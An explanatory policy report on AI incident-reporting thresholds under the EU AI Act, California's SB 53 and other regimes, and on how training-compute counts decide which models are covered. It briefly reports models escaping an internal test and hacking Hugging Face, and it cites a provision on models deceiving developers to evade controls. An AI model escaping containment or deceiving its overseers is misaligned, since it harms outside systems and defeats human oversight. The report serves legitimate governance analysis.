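# How classification thresholds decide which AI incidents are scrutinised

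## How a reporting rule decides what regulators see

An AI incident reporting law requires a company to tell a public authority about certain harmful or dangerous events involving its AI systems. The European Union's AI Act includes such duties, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose them on developers of the most advanced models. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the case for these laws is that companies understand their systems and the risks far better than governments do, and may prefer not to disclose bad news.

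No AI incident reporting law applies to every event. Each sets thresholds, in numbers or in words, that a model, a developer or an event must meet before a legal duty applies. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California's emergency services office said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the news site Mission Local. If an event falls below the threshold, the company usually decides whether anyone outside hears of it.

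### The questions in order

A company owes a report only if the answer to each of five questions is yes.

A reporting rule first has to establish whether it applies to a given model or developer. California's test uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) give the threshold as 10²⁶ operations in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how the EU's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect health, safety or rights, and to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". In much of the world, the question of coverage rarely arises because little AI governance is legally binding. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no developer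 of the most advanced models, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the provisions they examined were in binding law.

A reporting law also has a trigger, which is the kind of event or level of harm that starts the duty to report. An incident, in the plainest sense, is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, while a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Most triggers leave out near misses. California's SB 53 makes one exception, for models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls.

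The harm may also be too slight to require a report. Arnold and Llerena note that three of the four kinds of event reportable under SB 53 require actual harm. The threshold ranges from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines using terms such as "serious harm" without giving a figure.

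The next question is whether the AI caused the harm. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive, ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). An investigator can usually answer this for a collision involving a self-driving car. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of criteria to ten cases and found that the test fails for single exchanges when psychological harm builds up over months of conversation with a chatbot.

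Finally, a company can report only the incidents it knows about, and automated monitoring doesn't catch them all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Once the company knows about an incident, the EU AI Act gives it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. SB 53 allows fifteen days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

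A reporting deadline could run from several different dates. Suppose a model causes harm on 1 March, an engineer finds the evidence in a log on 10 April, and the company's lawyers conclude on 5 May that the event fits the legal definition. A fifteen-day deadline would expire on 16 March, 25 April or 20 May, depending on which date starts it. If it ran from the harm, the company would be in breach before its engineer found the evidence, but if it ran from the lawyers' conclusion, the company could postpone the deadline by postponing that conclusion. The European Commission's draft reporting template has separate entries for the start, end and detection of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it does not formally define these terms.

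A company may also know that an event happened without knowing whether it meets the earlier tests. It may take a long inquiry to establish whether a model deceived its developer, or how much an event raised the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that such conditions put things in the wrong order, because they require a company to have the facts before it must report, when the purpose of a report is to produce those facts.

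Gomez and colleagues use a different order, with causation first, to decide when an incident needs an international response. If an event must pass every test, the order affects which facts the company needs first, but not which events get through. Their design also sends some incidents straight to escalation without confirmation of harm. These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and loss of control by the developer.

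### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that AI systems contribute to 1,000 events in a year, which settles the question of causation, and that each of the other four questions excludes a share of the remaining events.

| Question | Share that passes | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the model or developer? | 60% | 600 |
| Does the event count as an incident? | 30% | 180 |
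| Is the harm severe enough? | 10% | 18 |
| Does the company recognise it in time? | 80% | about 14 |

The regulator receives about 14 reports, or 1.4% of the events. No single line looks extreme except perhaps severity, but the shares multiply.

If legislators lower the severity bar so that 20% of incidents pass instead of 10%, 36 events qualify and the regulator receives about 29 reports instead of 14. If they instead extend the law to every model and change nothing else, the total rises to 24. Perfect monitoring by companies would raise it only to 18, whereas removing the severity test would raise it to 144. The severity test has the largest potential effect because it excludes the largest share of incidents, so the wording of the harm definition can affect the final count more than the compute threshold does.

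The calculation assumes that the other shares stay the same, but they would probably change because smaller harms are harder to notice. If companies recognised only half of the 36 events in time, the lower threshold would produce 18 reports and most of the expected gain would be lost.

### Two errors, and the reasons for filtering

A reporting rule can fail by missing important events it was meant to catch, which is called under-detection, or by bringing in trivial ones. Moving a reporting threshold usually reduces one of these errors and increases the other. In the invented example, suppose that 40 of the 1,000 events deserved a regulator's attention and that 10 of the 14 reports concern those events. The rule has then missed 30 important events and brought in 4 trivial reports. With the lower severity bar and 29 reports, the regulator might learn of 18 important events but have to read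 11 trivial reports.

Officials can count the trivial reports they receive, but they have no record of the events they miss. An authority that adjusts its rule using only those reports will therefore tend to correct for over-reporting. To estimate how many events it misses, it needs a second source of information. In aviation, at least ten other systems supplement the main reporting channel, and one study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US regulator (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*).

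Sidhu and colleagues describe researchers' proposals to make every incident and near miss reportable, partly because harms that look insignificant one at a time can be severe in aggregate. The usual objection is that this creates too much work. Companies have to investigate and write up each event, and officials have to read the reports, often without software to sort them. California's emergency office defended its reading of SB 53 on similar lines, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

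The other reason is confidentiality. A useful report may contain private conversations, trade secrets or details of an unrepaired software flaw, and every additional report gives an agency more of this material. California addresses this by restricting access to reports after they are filed. The public cannot obtain them through records requests, CalMatters (2025) reported, and even the versions that go to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets.

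Arnold and Llerena think the cost argument is weak for the laws now in force, which require little more than a date and a short summary. They would require a brief notice for a wide range of events and keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. They add that if companies must report only mass casualties or enormous losses, the regulator learns little it would not have learned from the news. Their argument is persuasive about companies' costs but less so about the regulator's workload, because someone still has to read the notices, and a two-line summary may not be enough to tell an important event from a trivial one.

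### Definitions and records outside the law

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, has tried to give governments a common vocabulary. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that could happen, and ordinary harm from serious harm. The OECD's definitions create no duty to report, and each country can still choose which events to regulate.

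| OECD term | Link between the AI system and harm | Harms that count |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Its development, use or malfunction leads to harm, directly or indirectly | Injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | The same | Death or serious damage to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious violations of the same rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
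| AI hazard | Its development, use or malfunction could plausibly lead to harm | The same as for an AI incident |

The explanatory notes widen these terms. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. An incident can be a series of events, so several small incidents may together amount to a serious one. Near misses, however, count as hazards rather than incidents.

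The AI Incident Database uses a different threshold. Its editors record an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, without ruling on whether the allegation is true. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. The editors would class this as an incident because something outside the system prevented the injury, whereas the OECD would class it as a hazard. If the robot detected the fault and shut itself down, the editors would usually leave the event out because a built-in safeguard prevented the injury.

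Before admitting an event, the editors ask whether it is specific, whether an identifiable AI system helped to cause it, whether it involved harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. Severity matters much less than in the legal tests. A court filing that someone had to correct can qualify, but a chatbot that was offline for an afternoon normally cannot. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against setting the bar so high that only severe injury passes, or so low that every software defect does.

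The database contains 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporting by journalists and volunteers, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

The OECD's monitor is more automated. A service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, and check that label against the individual articles. If two of three articles about an event labelled an incident describe only a hazard, the label changes to hazard. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives two figures for the daily yield, around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another. It describes the result as probably only a subset of what happens worldwide.

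Both sources are useful for finding events that a law missed, because neither requires a company to decide that it owes a report. But both depend on publicity. A failure that stays inside a company's testing produces no news story, and the database's editors would normally exclude it anyway, so public records are least likely to contain the events that are hardest for a regulator to see. Public records also usually explain little about the events they do contain. They seldom include an AI agent's activity logs or its written reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes both as important for establishing causes.

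### Reporting, investigation and enforcement

A report is a notice to an authority that something happened. An investigation establishes how and why it happened, ideally with the power to demand documents. Enforcement imposes a consequence, such as a fine, on a company that broke a rule. An event can lead to any one of these without the others.

In California, reports under SB 53 go to the Office of Emergency Services, while the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Suffering an incident does not in itself break the law, so a company that reports one properly may never face a penalty. The attorney general can also seek a penalty against a company that conceals a reportable incident, but only after learning of it some other way. In the EU, reports lead to individual investigations, according to *A pragmatic classification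 framework*, but they go to different bodies, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them.

Investigations can also begin without a mandatory report. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then issued his own subpoena. Both knew of the intrusion because OpenAI had made it public. When an event falls below the reporting threshold and stays private, an attorney general has nothing on which to base an investigation.

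A company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it also has a reason to read every definition narrowly. Wei and Heim found that few systems are designed both for learning from incidents and for holding companies accountable, because fear of fines discourages the candour that learning requires. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. The US Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for aviation workers, with separate ones for groups such as pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers.

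## Deciding whether a model or developer is covered

Before deciding whether an event is reportable, a company has to know whether the law covers the model involved. The EU and California both start from training compute, but the EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can overrule the result for an individual model. California also considers the developer's revenue. SB 53 does not require a developer to report an incident involving a model below California's compute threshold, however many people were hurt.

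### The EU's tests

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. A model is in the lower tier if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". That definition contains no number, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a compute threshold. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

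The 10²³ FLOP figure is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech exceeds it, but the Commission would not class that model as general-purpose. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP could qualify. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

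Providers in the lower tier must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only providers in the upper tier, which consists of models "with systemic risk", must report incidents.

Under the EU AI Act, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. The July 2026 amendments left that figure unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

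According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run has finished. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that withheld an incident report while waiting for an answer would be in breach.

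The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10²⁵ FLOP if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the upper tier. It can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This power lets the EU cover a dangerous model that the compute test misses, but someone has to notice the model first. The power may also receive less attention than the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria.

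These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### California's tests

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. The law therefore applies from the start of a training run if the developer intends to exceed that threshold.

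A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A start-up that first exceeds that figure in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027. A small laboratory that belongs to a large technology company may already be one.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | Every frontier developer |
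| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Allow safety staff to disclose serious dangers without retaliation | Every frontier developer |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
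| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | Large frontier developers |
| Send the Office summaries of risk assessments on internal use, by default every three months | Large frontier developers |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for concerns | Large frontier developers |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that most of the law's requirements apply only when a developer meets both the compute and revenue tests. Incident reporting is an exception because it depends on compute alone, but the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, which meet both tests. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold must therefore report a critical safety incident, but it faces no fine under that provision if it fails to do so. The EU's Article 51 has no revenue test.

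The 10²⁶ figure is older than SB 53. DLA Piper (2025) points out that it matches the one in the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, which the federal government has since rescinded.

Legislators added a revenue test to SB 53 late, but their exclusion of smaller models matters more for incident reporting. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysed in July 2025, a "large developer" was anyone who had trained at least one foundation model above 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer had to report critical safety incidents involving any of its foundation models, including small ones. The committee proposed a revenue test of $100 million to spare start-ups. A later analysis by the same committee records that legislators, responding to opposition, raised the figure to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the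 compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Department of Technology now reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Other states and the federal government

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, places duties only on model developers, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. California usually allows fifteen days, so a developer covered by both laws would have to work to New York's deadline.

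Singer and colleagues noted that the federal government was still considering similar questions in November 2026. OpenAI has proposed its own framework to policymakers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal covers preemption, or federal law overriding state law, in far more detail than how it defines its thresholds. If Congress adopted preemption in that form, it could displace the state coverage tests before anyone had agreed on a replacement. SB 53 offers a less disruptive option, since it allows California's emergency office to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

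Elsewhere, a company may have no coverage test to apply. Schwab and colleagues found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in the twenty jurisdictions they studied do not define general-purpose AI. Definitions were more common in guidance and strategy documents, where they have the least legal effect.

A law could also define coverage without a compute figure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with a boundary expected to move as the technology and its uses change. This approach avoids a number that goes out of date, but a developer could not calculate before training whether its model would qualify. The Commission gave a similar reason for using compute in its guidelines. It considered a precise list of capabilities unworkable and wanted a test that small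 companies could check easily.

### How many models each line captures

The number of models in the EU's upper tier is growing. Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the months after April 2026, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* was published. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as "currently under review". Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models in this tier, subject to trade secrets. A complete list would make outside estimates unnecessary for this threshold.

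Estimates differ on how many models exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts put only a few models above it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at zero and describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs, yet it estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

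Brookings' figures are hard to reconcile with each other or with the law. A large frontier developer must have trained a frontier model, or begun to train one, as well as meet the revenue test. The count of five to eight may therefore include wealthy developers that do not meet the compute test. The description of the gap also looks wrong, because California's compute threshold is only ten times the EU's upper threshold, or one order of magnitude higher. Carnegie's "only a few" is more plausible for late 2025, and the number has probably risen since.

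Outside the companies, these counts can only be approximate, because developers often do not publish their training compute and analysts have to estimate it. Suppose analysts estimate that training a model took 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and they could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The true figure would then be between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is well above the EU's threshold but could be on either side of California's.

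The same problem affects judgements about whole companies. Schwab and colleagues treat Mistral AI (France) and Cohere (Canada) as below 10²⁶ at the end of July 2026, but they rely on third-party estimates.

SB 53 does little to fill the gap. The report that a developer must publish with a new frontier model covers matters such as the languages the model supports and restrictions on its use, but it need not state the training compute. However, the legislature told the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

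### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 covers a frontier model whether or not the developer releases it, because the definition depends on training alone. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. An event during a company's own testing can therefore fall within the law if it also meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

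The EU's position is less clear because its duties apply to providers that place a model on the market. The Commission interprets that phrase broadly, and according to its FAQ, it includes internal use that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that a bank runs privately to assess loan applications would probably count. A model that only helps a developer's researchers run experiments might not, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If such a model caused harm during a test, its developer might not have to report it to the EU under these rules, even if the model's compute were far above 10²⁵ FLOP.

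The Commission might still know that the model existed. Its FAQ requires providers to notify it of models with systemic risk during development, which can be well before release.

### Fine-tuned and open-weight models

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that EU guidelines treat a model fine-tuned by its original provider as the same model. Another company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification.

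A company that modifies someone else's model may not know how much compute was used to train the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the company can instead compare the compute used for its modification with a third of the legal threshold (about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this level. But coverage ultimately depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indication of that. So the Commission could still pursue a company that made a model much more dangerous with little compute, although the company would have had little reason to think it was covered.

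California's SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later modifications the developer makes. To be a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. On a natural reading, a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer. The original developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but SB 53 does not specify whether that phrase includes a copy altered by someone else.

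SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The EU relieves providers of freely licensed open-source models of some paperwork, but not if the model presents systemic risk. The provider of an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has the same incident-reporting duty as the provider of a closed one. It is less likely to learn of an incident, since it cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers.

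### Small models from large developers

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from Anthropic, which also makes some of the world's most capable models. SB 53 applies its compute test to each model separately, so whether it covers Haiku depends on Haiku's own training compute. There is no public figure for that compute, so the answer is unknown. It could also depend on how California counts the compute used for any larger model that contributed to Haiku's training.

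If Haiku falls below 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 encourages but does not require Anthropic to report a critical safety incident involving it. Under the July 2025 draft, Haiku's size would not have mattered as long as Anthropic had trained at least one model above that threshold. Under the final wording, a developer can be required to report an event involving its largest model but not the same event, with the same injuries, involving a smaller one. The legislature acknowledged part of this risk in the law, finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

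It is also unknown whether Haiku exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though a model can reach that threshold with a tenth of the compute. The Commission could designate Haiku regardless of its compute, and a company that built it into a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, could have its own duty to report serious incidents. Outsiders cannot apply any compute-based test in New York or Illinois to Haiku until they know how much compute it used.

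California's protections for employees cover more models than its reporting duty does. They apply to catastrophic risks from any foundation model, not only frontier models, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. If Anthropic meets that definition, an employee responsible for such risks could warn the attorney general about a grave danger from Haiku even if the company had no duty to report it. The state would then depend on that employee to recognise the danger and come forward.

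## Counting training compute and the ways to stay under the line

Anyone who knows the size of a language model and the amount of text its developer trained it on can estimate its training compute with one multiplication. The European Commission's guidelines give the usual approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

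A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, though it would cross the threshold with 24 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, needs about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. Erben and colleagues also give a more detailed calculation for Llama that includes the extra compute needed for very long training texts, and the result is only about 6% higher.

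Some large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but someone who used the total parameter count would get 5.4 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

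A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would reach the EU's threshold in 18 days and California's in about six months, while 100,000 of them would reach California's in 29 days.

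Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so they recommend that developers report both. The Commission lets a provider choose its own method, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and so doesn't notify the Commission, could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

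### What the EU and California include

California counts the compute used in the original training run and in later modifications, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Under the EU's broader principle, a provider should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from some exclusions that the European Commission lists in its guidelines.

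| Computation | EU (10²⁵ threshold) | SB 53 (10²⁶ threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded output | Not listed |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not listed |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | Does not count | Not listed |
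| Training a reward model to score this one's answers | Does not count | Not listed |
| Safety evaluations and failed experiments | Does not count | Not listed |
| Computation when people use the model | Does not count | Does not count |

The EU applies this broad count only to the systemic-risk threshold. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

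Synthetic data, meaning training material generated by another model, can push a model over the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model described earlier used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its developer had a private 400-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth for training, that would add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at about two operations per parameter per token. The EU counts all of it, including the compute for the discarded nine-tenths, so the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold.

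As the guidelines are worded, the developer could bring the count back down to 6.3 × 10²⁴ by making the synthetic data public. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That reason makes sense for a company that collected the data from the web, but less sense for the company that generated it.

Few models depend on synthetic data this heavily. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes Microsoft's phi-4 as an extreme case, and generating its synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training.)

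### Modifying someone else's model

The European Commission set its limit for modifying another company's model at a third of the original training compute, rather than a fixed amount, because training on the same extra data takes more compute with a larger model. A third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model above and about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 405-billion-parameter model. In both cases, that is enough to train on about 5 trillion additional tokens.

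The Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because the compute used for modifications may increase over time. California considered a fixed figure instead. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

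Both approaches assume that a small amount of training makes a small difference. That is often wrong for dangerous behaviour, because a company can undo a model's safety training with little compute. One of the external studies that the European Commission (2025) published to inform its work on the Act proposes classifying modified models by changes in their behaviour.

### Distillation from a larger model

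In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can become much more capable than its own training run would suggest. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

The EU does not count a teacher model's training compute toward the student model's total, and California's list does not mention it. The EU probably does count the compute that a private teacher uses to produce examples for the student, but this is usually much less than the teacher's training compute.

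Suppose a laboratory uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher model that it never releases, and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a student model that it sells to the public. SB 53 covers the teacher, but the student is below both thresholds. If the student contributes to someone's death, SB 53 does not require a report, and the EU's rules for models with systemic risk require one only if the Commission has designated the student.

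A reasonable argument for leaving out the teacher's compute is that one teacher may train ten students, and adding its full compute to each of them would put even a weak student over the threshold. Erben and colleagues also point out that it is extremely difficult to work out how much a supporting model's compute adds to the final model's capability.

Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, create a similar gap because the EU does not count the compute used to train them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers credited a strong reward model for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

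### Splitting the work and reusing models

Two companies can also divide the training between them. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and company B licenses it and adds another 2.5 × 10²⁴. Training the finished model took 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is above the EU's threshold. But company A's version was below that threshold, and company B added 31% of the original compute, just under the one-third mark in the European Commission's indicative test. Under that test, neither company has to report serious incidents as the provider of a model with systemic risk.

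The arrangement would not always work. If company B trains the model on company A's behalf, the Commission treats all the training as company A's. If company B doesn't know how much compute company A used and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the limit for the modification at a third of 10²³ FLOP, which company B has far exceeded. Company B would then be a provider and would have to count the compute in the model it started from, which takes the total over 10²⁵ FLOP. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could treat company B as a provider even if it stayed under that limit.

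SB 53 appears to have a similar gap, because its test counts each developer's own training compute. If company A used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and company B used another 3 × 10²⁵ to train it further, the model's total would exceed the threshold but neither company's share would.

A company can achieve much the same result without a partner by starting from an open-weight model. In the EU, a provider that builds on existing weights must count the compute used to produce them, and if it combines several old models into a new one, it must count the compute for each. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the old models, arguing that combining models tends to draw on abilities they already have. The Commission's rule is stricter, but it has little effect on a company whose own contribution stays below a third.

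### More computation at the time of use

A model can give better answers if it uses more computation on each one, for example by reasoning at length or combining many attempts. This is called inference scaling, and neither the EU nor California counts this computation.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early demonstration. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4o, the model on which o1 was probably based. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's best guess is that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Both legal counts would include that training, but an increase of 10% seldom moves a model across a threshold. The counts would exclude the extra computation that o1 performed for each answer.

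More recent results involve much smaller models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a technique that let a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. By the formula above, a model of that size would need over 400 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold, and developers have typically used tens of trillions. Goemans and colleagues also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These results on particular tests do not make the smaller models equal in general, but an incident may require only one dangerous skill.

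The software around a model can also make it more capable without adding to its training compute. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and the system found a previously unknown security flaw. Anyone with access to a capable model can build such tools.

The legal counts could become more informative as reasoning training grows. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the compute used for this training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and might soon exceed the compute used for pre-training. The EU and California both count reinforcement learning, so a developer that improves its model this way will eventually see a large increase in its total. The counts would still exclude the compute that users pay for when they run the model.

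### Principles for a stricter count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven rules to make counts of training compute harder to manipulate. The EU follows some of them.

| Principle | Current EU practice |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on the project, including teacher models and abandoned training runs | Excludes both |
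| Leave out open resources that the developer obtained free from others | Leaves out public synthetic data but counts existing model weights |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Leaves out safety testing but counts safety training that updates the model |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Allows a 30% margin of error |
| Require an itemised report that an auditor can check | Requires an estimate and a description of the method when a provider notifies the Commission |
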